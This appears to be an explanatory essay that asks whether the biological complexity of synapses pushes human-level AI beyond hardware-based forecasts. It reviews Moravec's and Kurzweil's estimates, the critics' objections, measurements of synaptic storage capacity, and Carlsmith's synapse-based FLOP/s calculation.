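# Does the complexity of synapses put human-level AI further off than hardware forecasts suggest?

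## Hardware-based forecasts and the objection from synapses

Since the 1970s, a few researchers have tried to date the arrival of human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do the mental work people do, with hardware-based forecasts, which predict when computers will match the brain's computing power. They start with a brain compute estimate, the number of operations per second that would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. They then plot the cost of computing over time to find the year when an affordable machine reaches that number. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts, and both expected cheap hardware of the necessary power in or around the 2020s.

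Critics reply that the brain is far more complicated than these estimates allow. They often point to the synapse, the junction through which one neuron passes a signal to another. A forecaster may count a synapse as one simple operation, but biologists see chemical machinery that grows, shrinks and changes its behaviour with use. The critics argue that if synapses do much more than the forecasters counted, human-level AI must be much further off.

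### Neurons, synapses and operations

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It receives signals through its dendrites, branches that may transform those signals before they reach the cell body. If enough excitation builds up, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike down a long fibre called the axon. The axon branches and ends at synapses. At a typical synapse, a spike releases chemicals (neurotransmitters) that cross a narrow gap and make the next neuron a little more or less likely to fire. The synaptic weight is how strongly a spike arriving at that synapse affects the receiving neuron. Weights change with experience. Plasticity is any change in synapses or neurons that results from activity and underlies learning.

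The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and its cortex, the folded outer layer, has more than 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, according to *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, by the research company Galois. Estimates for the whole brain usually run from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That range spans a factor of ten, but forecasters in this area rarely claim more precision than that.

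Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current language models, have connections loosely modeled on synapses. Each connection has a stored number, called a weight or parameter, and training adjusts these numbers. Much of the argument depends on how much the differences between these connections and real synapses matter.

The standard unit of computation is the FLOP, which Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, defines as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs each second. A FLOP/s figure for a brain is an estimate of how much arithmetic per second a computer would need to perform the same tasks, and it doesn't assume that neurons do arithmetic. Older forecasts use instructions or "calculations" per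 second. These units don't convert exactly to FLOP/s, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

Inference compute, the number of operations needed to run an AI model, is also distinct from training compute, the number needed to produce it. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times the roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP it uses to label one picture. Moravec and Kurzweil compared the brain's compute with that needed to run a machine. Some later forecasters derive a training requirement from an estimate of the brain's compute.

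### How Moravec and Kurzweil got their dates

Moravec became interested in how much computing power AI needs through his work on robot vision. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in the early 1970s his laboratory's computer was extremely slow at even simple stereo vision. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec compared switching events in the brain with switching in circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take about 10¹² operations per second, a million times what AI researchers had. In 1974 he estimated that a project on the scale of Apollo could build such a machine in about ten years, but nobody offered to fund it.

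Moravec redid the estimate for his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He scaled up from computer-vision programs that roughly match the retina and arrived at 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain. In *The Universal Robot*, he put this at ten thousand times the power of a Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the period. He extrapolated the historical fall in computing costs and expected a $10,000 machine of that power by about 2020 or 2030.

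A decade later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) raised the figure tenfold to 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of that. But Moravec doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to do what a person could do, so he set his threshold at a "brain" costing about $1,000. Computing power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He expected this trend to bring home computers to 10¹⁴ instructions per second before 2030.

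The arithmetic is short. Suppose a machine at a given price delivers C operations per second today, the brain's tasks need R, and power at that price doubles every d years. Then the wait is

d × log₂(R / C) years.

Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, questioned whether AI advances at the speed of hardware. Moravec then worked through his own example. He started with a 100-MIPS workstation and assumed that full AI requires 100 million MIPS and that the cost of computing halves every year. The millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings, so full AI arrives in year 20.

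Hanson, an economist, had pointed out that many AI researchers chose problems where the main limit was the knowledge stored in a program, so a faster processor might not help. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computing power, but under the conditions of the time he called computer power "the pacing factor for AI". He expected engineers to find the programs by trial and error because, he argued, natural intelligence had evolved through no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including failures. He didn't expect them to finish as soon as the hardware was available. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that by 2050 robots with brains of 100 trillion instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence, about twenty years after his date for the hardware.

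Kurzweil counted connections. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, took 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections for each, and 200 calculations per second in every connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

The 200 reflects the roughly five milliseconds that a neuron needs to reset after firing. The formula counts one calculation each time a synapse acts and ignores anything else the synapse does. Kurzweil still thought the result was "conservatively high", and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. He reached that date by assuming that hardware suited to neural-network calculations would do them at least a hundred times more cheaply than ordinary processors, which he estimated would bring the date forward by about six years. Without that assumption, his projection would have given a date in the late 2020s.

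He was more willing than Moravec to call software a separate problem. He described the hardware as "necessary but not sufficient", and in Edge's interview *The Singularity* he called the software the more controversial part of his forecast. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's processing power around 2020 and that people would have "largely mastered" the software of intelligence by 2029. He preferred to get the software by scanning a brain and copying its design into machines. The first scans would be of a frozen brain, one thin slice at a time, and later ones would send robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of a living brain.

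Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* kept the date 2029, now as the year by which a computer would pass the Turing test by holding a conversation that a judge could not tell from a person's. He expected the Singularity, his name for technological change so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history, around 2045. He argued that knowledge of the brain would arrive in time because the resolution of scanning tools and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year. *Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs this argument and objects that Kurzweil shows software knowledge growing fast in some sense but never measures its progress in years, so he does not establish that it keeps up with the hardware.

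The estimates differ by a factor of 2,000, from 10¹³ in Moravec's 1988 book to 2 × 10¹⁶ in Kurzweil's essay, but the dates the two men forecast for the hardware differ by about a decade.

### The objection and its two versions

The science journalist John Horgan raised the objection in his Scientific American column *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*. He was responding to Terry Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute who had called the reverse-engineering of the brain "increasingly plausible". Horgan began with the standard estimate of the brain's computing power. With 100 billion brain cells, each linked to as many as 100,000 others, and one spike per synapse per second, the brain performs at least a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations per second. He agreed that computers were approaching that speed, but he questioned the estimate's assumptions that the neuron is the brain's basic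 unit and the spike its basic unit of information. The brain might, he wrote, process information "at many levels below and above that of individual neurons and synapses".

Horgan also objected that nobody knows how the brain encodes information. It may use many codes that keep changing with experience, so the people who build simulations "don't know what to include in a simulation and what to leave out". He cited two supercomputer projects of the time. Dharmendra Modha of IBM had simulated about as many neurons as a cat's brain contains, and Henry Markram, whose Blue Brain Project used far more detailed neurons, had accused Modha of "mass deception" for calling the result a simulation. Horgan thought Markram had gained very little from the extra detail. Neither program had senses or a body, and both produced signals like those of a brain asleep or in a seizure.

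Horgan's column contains two arguments that often travel together. One is about the quantity of computation and the other about human knowledge. Set out as premises, the compute version runs:

1. Synapses, and the neurons they belong to, perform much more computation than the brain compute estimates count.
2. A human-level machine must match that computation.
3. So the FLOP/s required are higher than the forecasters assumed, perhaps by several orders of magnitude.
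4. So human-level AI will arrive much later than they predicted.

The understanding version runs:

1. Intelligence depends on the detailed workings of synapses and neurons.
2. Engineers must understand those workings before they can build a machine with human-level intelligence.
3. Neuroscience gains that understanding slowly, and faster computers do little to hurry it.
4. So human-level AI is a long way off, however cheap computing becomes.

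The compute version of the objection is older than Horgan's column. In the commentary on Moravec's paper to which Hanson contributed, Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist by training, doubted that the retina, a flat and highly specialised tissue, was a fair sample of the dense three-dimensional cortex. He counted 10¹⁴ links between groups of cortical neurons, with 100 spikes per second along each and one instruction per spike, which gave 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that counting switching events was a poor way to measure computation, because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it."

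Two years later, the journalist Edward Rothstein raised the point with Kurzweil in a discussion published as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000). He suggested that the brain might be "many orders of magnitude more intricate than you think", and that a machine might therefore take longer to reproduce it. Kurzweil defended his estimate but said that an error would make little difference, since being off by a factor of a thousand would mean a delay of only nine years.

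More recent critics have a different target because they can look at working AI systems. Simple Heart's blog post *Why Brains Beat AI* responds to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose forecast of a dangerous cascade in AI development by 2027 drew wide press attention in 2025. Its writer, who claims no expertise in AI engineering, objects to comparing the number of parameters in a model with the number of synapses in a brain. The writer argues that an introductory neuroscience textbook describes hundreds of mechanisms and that AI mostly exploits one of them, the synaptic connection. The main example of what AI leaves out is dendrites. The writer concludes that progress may stall if intelligence comes from more than synaptic connections. That could mean that machines need more operations, or that they need mechanisms nobody has yet worked out how to build, and the writer doesn't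 say which.

Galois more clearly emphasizes the limits of our understanding. Neuroscientists know a great deal about single neurons and a fair amount about which brain regions support which abilities. On this account, they lack a theory of how circuits of neurons produce language, complex reasoning or explicit memory, and that lack "may be the ultimate limiting factor" on human-like AI. Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, goes further than either version, arguing that devices able to replicate people would need new computing paradigms, partly because neurons do more complex things than transistors. If she is right, the obstacle is the kind of machine, and a higher FLOP/s figure would not capture it.

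Each premise can fail separately, and in the early exchanges forecasters attacked different ones. Moravec, replying to Sandberg, could accept that the brain is busy because he denied that a machine has to reproduce that activity. Kurzweil, answering Rothstein, supposed for the sake of argument that the brain needed a thousand times the computation he had counted, and denied that this would move the date far. He also disputed the claim that cells compute more than he had counted, writing in his 2001 essay that most of a neuron's complexity keeps the cell alive and has nothing to do with processing information. Any one of these replies, if correct, would be enough to defeat the compute version of the objection, even if the others are wrong.

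The understanding version also has weak points. Galois concedes that human-level AI might come from networks that look very little like a brain, much as early carmakers managed without studying the physiology of horses. Kurzweil would dispute that neuroscience is progressing slowly. The argument also counts more against Kurzweil's forecast than Moravec's. Kurzweil meant to get his software chiefly by reverse-engineering the brain, so slow progress in neuroscience would directly delay his schedule. Moravec was counting on trial and error, which can succeed without a theory of the synapse.

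## What a synapse does and how much it can store

Kurzweil counted as one calculation a chain of chemical events in a synapse that lasts a few milliseconds. A slower chain, which can last for hours, changes how strongly the synapse will act in future.

Critics point to both chains, but the two affect a forecast differently. The fast chain passes on a signal, so it affects how many operations per second a computer would need. The slow chain keeps a record of past activity, so it mostly affects how much memory the computer would need. Bits of storage don't convert into operations per second, because a system can hold a great deal of information without computing anything.

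### From a spike to a change in voltage

When a spike reaches the end of an axon, it opens channels in the membrane and calcium flows in. The neurotransmitter sits nearby in tiny membrane bubbles called vesicles. A group of proteins called the SNARE complex attaches vesicles to the cell's outer membrane, and calcium triggers release by binding to another protein, synaptotagmin 1, according to *Probabilities of evoked and spontaneous synaptic transmission at individual active zones*. The vesicle then fuses with the membrane and empties into the gap.

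A spike makes release more likely but often triggers none. According to *Selective, genetically induced increase in synaptic vesicle priming*, the probability of release varies a hundredfold across synapses. *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses* showed that when this probability is low, each synapse in one well-studied set in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming new memories, typically releases a single vesicle at a time.

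Most excitatory synapses use glutamate as their transmitter. The glutamate crosses the gap and binds to AMPA receptors, which are channels that then open and let positively charged ions into the receiving neuron. This moves the voltage across the neuron's membrane a little closer to the level at which it fires. The effect fades within tens of milliseconds. An inhibitory synapse uses a different transmitter, usually GABA, and makes firing less likely.

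A modeller can reduce a synapse to one number, its weight, and add that number to the receiving neuron's total whenever a spike arrives. This leaves out short-term plasticity, in which a rapid burst of spikes temporarily changes a synapse's strength. Some synapses become more likely to release a vesicle with each spike in the burst, while others run low on vesicles and weaken. Models of short-term plasticity usually add two variables per synapse, one for the supply of vesicles and one for the release probability. Forecasters disagree about how many FLOPs to allow for each spike that arrives at a synapse.

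### How the weight changes

Glutamate also binds to NMDA receptors. A magnesium ion normally blocks the receptor's channel and leaves only when the receiving neuron's voltage has risen. The channel therefore passes current when glutamate arrives while the receiving neuron is active. Calcium ions carry some of that current.

Most excitatory synapses sit on spines, small bulbs that stick out from a dendrite. Calcium entering a spine switches on an enzyme called CaMKII, which attaches phosphate groups to proteins. CaMKII also attaches them to itself, and then stays active after the calcium has gone. Active CaMKII helps trap AMPA receptors drifting through the membrane nearby, according to the review *Activity-dependent diffusion trapping of AMPA receptors as a key step*. With more AMPA receptors, the same amount of glutamate produces a larger change in voltage. Neuroscientists call a lasting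 increase of this kind long-term potentiation, and the spine usually grows too. A weaker but longer calcium signal can have the opposite effect, called long-term depression.

The essential mechanism may be fairly simple. *CaMKII autophosphorylation is the only enzymatic event required for synaptic memory* reports experiments with four mutant forms of the enzyme. They indicate that potentiation requires CaMKII to phosphorylate itself and to bind to part of the NMDA receptor, but not to phosphorylate other synaptic proteins, which many researchers had thought was its purpose. Nicoll and Schulman (2023) reviewed forty years of this research in *Synaptic memory and CaMKII* and proposed what they call a relatively simple model.

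Even so, synapses have many parts. Surveys of rodent brains have found more than 400 kinds of protein in preparations of synaptic vesicles, from 200 to more than 1,000 in the dense patch of receptors and scaffolding on the receiving side, and more than 3,000 in whole nerve endings. These surveys pooled material from enormous numbers of synapses, so nobody knows exactly how many kinds a single synapse contains. Some of the proteins do jobs that any part of a cell needs, such as supplying energy.

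### A thousand switches

Stephen Smith, then a professor of molecular and cellular physiology at Stanford, made a well-known comparison between synapses and computers. A university news article, *New imaging method developed at Stanford reveals stunning details of brain connections* (Goldman, 2010), quoted him as saying that a synapse is "more like a microprocessor" than an on/off switch, and that it "may contain on the order of 1,000 molecular-scale switches". Smith added that a single brain has more switches than all the computers, routers and internet connections on Earth.

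The article announced *Single-Synapse Analysis of a Diverse Synapse Population*, a study by Micheva, Busse and colleagues (2010). Smith's group cut mouse cortex into slices 70 nanometres thick and stained them with antibodies that stick to particular proteins and glow in different colours. They applied three antibodies, photographed the slices, rinsed the antibodies off and started again with the next three. Software assembled the photographs into a three-dimensional image in which each synapse had its own signature, based on 17 proteins. One of these, synapsin I, marked nearly every synapse. The group used the other 16 to distinguish glutamate synapses from GABA synapses and to divide the glutamate synapses into four subtypes.

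The group didn't count switches, and they couldn't have watched any switch change state because the tissue was dead and sliced. The figure of 1,000 is an expert's rough guess, and even a correct count would only set an upper limit on storage. A synapse with 1,000 switches could store 1,000 bits if every switch were independent and held its position, but far fewer if many of them moved together.

Later imaging gives some reason to expect that a synapse's size and chemistry vary together. In *Data-driven synapse classification reveals a logic of glutamate receptor diversity*, Micheva, Simhal and colleagues sorted mouse synapses by the receptors they contain and suggested that the large ones rich in AMPA receptors may have undergone potentiation. If so, size and chemistry carry some of the same information. To estimate operations per second, we would instead need to know how often each switch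 flips and whether flipping it changes what the neuron does.

### Twenty-six sizes

Measuring how precisely the brain sets a synapse's strength is a more direct way to find out what the synapse stores. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) did this in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, using tissue from the hippocampus of adult rats. Stronger synapses have larger spine heads, so the team used head volume to estimate strength. From electron microscope images, they reconstructed every synapse in a block about six thousandths of a millimetre across and looked for places where one axon made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses in such a pair receive the same spikes and sit on the same stretch of the receiving cell, so their spine heads should match in size if experience sets synaptic strength precisely.

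Across 17 pairs from three rats, the two spines in each pair matched closely, with a typical spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083. Where one axon contacted two different dendrites, the spread was 0.39, and the spines were no more alike than spines chosen at random.

Bartol and colleagues then worked out how many sizes an ideal observer could tell apart. The largest spine head was 60 times the volume of the smallest. They counted two sizes as distinguishable if the observer would classify a spine correctly 69 percent of the time, a common threshold in the study of perception. With a spread of 0.083, that means sizes about 17 percent apart, and the number of steps needed to cover the range is

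N = log(60) / log(1.17) ≈ 26.

Picking out one of 26 possibilities takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits.

Those 4.7 bits could not be recovered from a single spike, because release is so unreliable. Bartol and colleagues calculated how long a synapse must average its activity to set its size this precisely. With a release probability of 0.1, it takes about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike per second, and with a probability of 0.5, it takes 145 spikes, or about two and a half minutes.

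The figure of 26 depends partly on the method. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) sorted 288 spine heads from the original block of tissue into bins as wide as the typical difference within a pair. They counted 24 sizes and estimated a capacity of between 4.1 and 4.59 bits. They also found that the older method was sensitive to outliers. Adding one unusually large spine from an earlier data set raised the older method's count from 26 to 39, but the new method's count only from 24 to 25. Even the larger increase is modest in bits, from 4.7 to 5.3, because each additional bit requires twice as many sizes. A bigger worry is that the new estimate of precision is based on ten pairs of synapses. Samavat and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound, since a synapse may store information in ways that don't show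 up in the size of its spine.

Estimates for other parts of the brain are lower. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* (Samavat, 2022) applied the binning method to the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, and found only 5 distinct sizes, or 2 bits. Half an hour after stimulation that caused long-term potentiation, there were 10 sizes, or 3 bits, and the increase lasted at least two hours. A synapse's capacity evidently depends on its location and recent activity.

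Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, used published measurements from several mammals, including humans, to estimate that there are 2 to 3 bits of information in a spine's volume or surface area and 4 to 5 bits in its length. But their method measures how much spines vary, whatever the cause. Bartol and colleagues had found that pairs of spines with a shared history hardly matched in neck length, though they did match in head volume. Some of the information in spine length may therefore be noise rather than stored memory.

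### Evidence for two-state synapses

The lowest estimate comes from a map of mouse visual cortex. In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022) measured the spine heads at 1,960 synapses among 334 neurons, all of one class. Two overlapping groups, one small and one large, fitted the sizes better than a single distribution. In 160 cases, one neuron contacted another exactly twice. Both synapses were small in about half of these pairs and both were large in about a third, so mixed pairs were uncommon. But when both synapses were in the same group, their exact sizes were unrelated.

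This suggests that shared activity determines whether a synapse is small or large, and that something else causes the remaining variation in size. Dorkenwald and colleagues suspect spontaneous fluctuations. If they're right, experience stores about one bit per synapse, and much of the apparent precision in synapse size comes from these fluctuations.

They rightly call this argument tentative. The test for two separate peaks only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and the peaks disappeared when they included synapses from axons that they couldn't trace back to a cell body. Their result also doesn't necessarily contradict the rat data, because Bartol's pairs sat within a few microns of each other, while the typical pair in the mouse study was about 46 microns apart, often on different branches. Chemical signals confined to a short stretch of dendrite could help match neighbouring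 synapses precisely and leave distant ones only roughly matched. Nobody has yet measured both kinds of pair in the same tissue in a way that would settle the question.

Coarse weights may reduce the brain's storage capacity only a little. In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) calculated how much a neuron can store when its synapses have only a few levels. It stores about as much as a neuron with continuous, unlimited weights, up to a critical number of synapses per neuron that is comparable to the numbers found in biology.

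### Adding up the brain's storage

The usual way to estimate total storage is to multiply the bits per synapse by the number of synapses. At 4.7 bits per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 59 terabytes, and 10¹⁵ synapses hold about 590 terabytes.

| Assumption | Bits per synapse | Total for 10¹⁴ synapses | Total for 10¹⁵ synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states (Dorkenwald and colleagues) | 1 | 12.5 TB | 125 TB |
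| Dentate gyrus before potentiation (Samavat) | 2 | 25 TB | 250 TB |
| 24 sizes, unevenly used (Samavat and colleagues) | 4.1 | 51 TB | 510 TB |
| 26 sizes (Bartol and colleagues) | 4.7 | 59 TB | 590 TB |
| 1,000 independent switches (Smith's remark) | 1,000 | 12,500 TB | 125,000 TB |

All of these totals extrapolate to the whole human brain from a figure for one synapse, usually based on a small sample of rodent tissue. They also assume an ideal observer who can inspect every synapse directly. A brain has to recover its memories through spikes, and the amount a network can store and retrieve that way may be quite different. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* draws this distinction. On the other hand, the totals leave out information in the wiring. If a new synapse could form on any of 1,000 possible partners, the choice of partner would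 carry up to 10 bits, twice as much as the synapse's size carries.

It also isn't clear that a person could fill this much space. Storing 59 terabytes over an eighty-year life would take almost 190,000 new bits every second, asleep and awake, and 590 terabytes would take ten times as many.

Machines can easily store synaptic weights at the measured precision. Artificial networks commonly store each weight in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 different values, more than Bartol found in the hippocampus. Twenty 30-terabyte hard disks would hold the largest measured total. Reading all those weights many times a second would require far faster and more expensive memory than disks, but that requirement depends on how often synapses act, and complexity inside each synapse doesn't change it.

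### What hidden states do for memory

New memories overwrite old ones, and a synapse with hidden internal states can slow this down. Theorists use this to explain why a synapse needs so much chemistry even if its weight is only a few bits, and their explanation gives the critics their best functional argument.

Take N synapses that can each be weak or strong. Each new experience assigns every synapse one of the two strengths at random, and each synapse adopts its assigned strength with probability q. To test for an old memory, an observer compares the original pattern with the present state of all the synapses. After t further experiences the match stands out from chance by a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly

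q√N × (1 − q)ᵗ,

and the memory has gone once this falls to about 1. With 100 million synapses and q at one half, a memory begins with a ratio of 5,000 but is lost after about a dozen more experiences. Making the synapses very reluctant to change stretches its life to a few thousand experiences, but then the ratio is less than 3 even at the start. Simple synapses can learn quickly or remember for a long time, and they can't do both.

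Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott found a way around this in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories* (2005). Their synapse still has only two strengths, but each strength has a series of hidden states. In the first state, the synapse switches easily to the other strength. Further events that favour its current strength can move it into states where switching is progressively harder. At any moment, some synapses in the population change readily and others hardly change at all, so a memory starts strong and then fades much more slowly than it would under exponential decay.

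In *A Memory Frontier for Complex Synapses* (2013), Subhaneel Lahiri and Surya Ganguli proved a limit on any such scheme. If N synapses each have M internal states, the area under the curve of signal-to-noise ratio against time can't exceed √N × (M − 1). A memory that needs a ratio of at least 1 therefore can't last longer than that number of experiences. Doubling the limit takes either roughly twice as many states per synapse or four times as many synapses.

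Marcus Benna and Fusi proposed an especially efficient design in *Computational Principles of Synaptic Memory Consolidation* (2016). It works like a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the synaptic weight, and each experience adds or removes a little liquid there. The change then seeps into the second beaker, the third and so on. In the standard version, each beaker is twice as wide as the one before and each tube carries half the flow, so each level changes about four times more slowly than the last. Liquid also flows back, so the slow beakers gradually pull the weight towards its older value. A memory's signal fades with time as 1/√t, and its lifetime grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses, N, rather than √N as in earlier models. With 100 million synapses, a memory would last on the order of ten thousand experiences in the earlier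 models and approaching 100 million in this one.

The design needs few variables per synapse. Each added beaker makes the longest timescale about four times longer, so the number of beakers grows only with the logarithm of N. 100 million synapses need about 13 variables each, and 10¹⁴ synapses need about 23. These small numbers are consistent with Lahiri and Ganguli's limit because each added variable multiplies the number of states a synapse can have. With ten levels each, 13 variables have 10¹³ combinations.

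So even the best argument that molecular complexity is useful requires only a dozen or two numbers per synapse, which a program could store without simulating any proteins. They would multiply the memory a machine needs by ten or twenty. They would slow it down much less, because the effect of a passing spike depends only on the visible weight. The hidden variables matter when the synapse learns, and the slow ones rarely need updating. Christos Kaplanis, Murray Shanahan and Claudia Clopath put Benna and Fusi's synapses into artificial learning agents in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) and found that the agents forgot less of their earlier tasks.

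The theory is also limited as an account of the brain because it assumes a stream of random, unrelated memories, while real experiences resemble one another and animals rehearse some of them. In a computer, engineers can also keep old training data and mix it with the new.

### Memory inside the cell

A more radical theory is that memories are not stored in synapses at all. Charles Gallistel, a psychologist at Rutgers University, set it out with Adam King in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009) and has defended it since. He argues that animals remember quantities, such as the length of an interval or the distance to a nest, and later use them in calculations. A synaptic weight blends the effects of many experiences, and he sees no way for the brain to recover the original quantities from it. He thinks neurons probably store such numbers in molecules, perhaps RNA or something similar,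 much as a cell stores the sequence of a gene.

Gallistel's favourite evidence comes from *Memory Trace and Timing Mechanism Localized to Cerebellar Purkinje Cells* (2014), in which Fredrik Johansson and colleagues stimulated the input fibres of single neurons in the cerebellum of ferrets, then gave a second signal after a fixed delay. The neurons learned to pause their firing at about the right moment. The input was a steady train of pulses with no timing information, which suggests that the cell had stored the interval internally. Defenders of molecular memory also point to the instability of synapses. Small spines can disappear within days, as Karbowski and Urban note, yet people keep some memories for decades.

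Samuel Gershman, a Harvard psychologist, took these arguments seriously but still gave synapses a role in storing information. In *The Molecular Memory Code and Synaptic Plasticity* (2023), he proposed that molecules inside the cell store the brain's model of how the world produces what the senses detect. Synapses would store the parameters for quickly inferring the likely causes of what the senses detect.

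Defenders of the synapse have good replies to Gallistel. A memory can survive the loss of individual spines if it is stored in the pattern across a large population, as Karbowski and Urban think. In *Engineering a Memory with LTD and LTP* (2014), Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues taught rats to fear the stimulation of a particular nerve pathway. Weakening the synapses there removed the fear response, and strengthening them brought it back. This is strong evidence that synaptic strength controls whether a memory is expressed, but it doesn't quite prove that the brain stores the memory in the synapse. Gallistel could say that the experimenters had cut off access to a record kept elsewhere. The ferrets' neurons might time a fraction of a second with the slow chemistry of their receptors and ion channels, without a code written in RNA. The main weakness of Gallistel's theory is that nobody has shown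 how a neuron would write an arbitrary number into a molecule and read it back during behaviour.

If Gallistel is right anyway, the totals in the table could be far too low. Each unit of an RNA strand can carry two bits, so three units would store more information than one of Bartol's synapses does, and a neuron has room for a great many units. The number of operations per second would rise only if neurons also calculated with those molecules at high speed. Gallistel's theory does require neurons to calculate with them, but an animal needs the durations and distances he describes at the pace of its behaviour, which is slow for a computer.

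## Estimating the brain's operations per second from its synapses

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate how many operations per second would cover all of the brain's signalling, including the fast events at its synapses. His employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive so that it could decide what to fund. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He gave most weight to one that, like Kurzweil's, starts by counting synapses.

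Carlsmith reasoned that events inside a neuron can affect what a person does only if they change the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A program that reproduced those signals could ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. He split the cost into three parts:

total FLOP/s = standard signalling + learning + other signals.

Standard signalling covers the passage of spikes across synapses and the process that makes each neuron fire or stay silent. The synapses' share is

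number of synapses × spikes arriving at each per second × FLOPs per spike.

The lowest plausible inputs give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the highest give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The number of synapses and the rate at which neurons fire are each uncertain by a factor of ten. The critics' argument concerns the third input, the number of operations a computer needs each time a spike arrives, which is uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

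The synapse count assumes about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Better counts are hard to get because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death.

### How often neurons fire

Kurzweil assumed that every connection acts 200 times a second, which is close to the fastest rate a neuron can sustain. Carlsmith used an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, based mainly on evidence about the brain's energy use.

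A spike uses a lot of energy because, afterwards, pumps in the membrane have to push ions back to where they came from, and cells have to recycle the transmitter. This energy comes from ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled up a detailed energy budget for rat neurons to human ones, which have longer fibres and more synapses. He estimated that one spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, about half of them for its effects on the receiving neurons.

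He then worked out what the human neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, can afford. Its glucose consumption supplies about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. Half of that runs the ion pumps, and most of the pumps' share goes to keeping cells at their resting voltage. About 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute remain to reverse the ion flows that spikes cause, at 2.2 billion per spike. With 19 billion neurons, the average rate is

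3.9 × 10²⁰ / (60 × 2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second.

Lennie repeated the calculation with fairly extreme values that all lowered the estimated energy per spike, and still got only 0.94 spikes per second. On his best estimates, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 would use more than the whole body. Single neurons can fire much faster for a while, and some in monkeys reach 100 spikes per second during a task. But the energy supply could support strong signals (ten spikes in a fifth of a second) from only about one in 312 cortical neurons at any moment.

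Electrode recordings usually show higher rates. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* cites averages of 3 to 4 spikes per second in the visual cortex of cats and 14 to 18 in macaques. Those averages are probably about ten times too high, because experimenters tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, and these may be 90 percent of the total. AI Impacts estimates 0.1 to 2 spikes per second for the human brain. This is only a partly independent check on Lennie's estimate, because AI Impacts extrapolated its whole-brain figure of 0.29 from his figure for the cortex. The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to assume 1 to 10 spikes per second.

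The brain's energy supply also makes it unlikely that the synapse count and the firing rate are both at the top of their ranges, because a spike uses more energy when it reaches more synapses. Lennie's numbers imply about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the neocortex. At a firing rate of 0.16 spikes per second, those synapses would receive about 5 × 10¹³ spikes per second in total.

If neurons average one spike per second, Kurzweil overstated the activity at each synapse by a factor of 200. Each spike could then take 200 times as much computation as he allowed without raising his total of 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

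### Why one addition might be enough

Leaving learning aside, the simplest model of a synapse adds its weight to the receiving neuron's total when a spike arrives, which takes one FLOP. The computer doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't.

Artificial networks use two FLOPs for each connection, a multiplication and an addition. But researchers usually compare an artificial neuron's output to a firing rate, and a real neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate. That comparison therefore implies fewer than two FLOPs per spike at each synapse.

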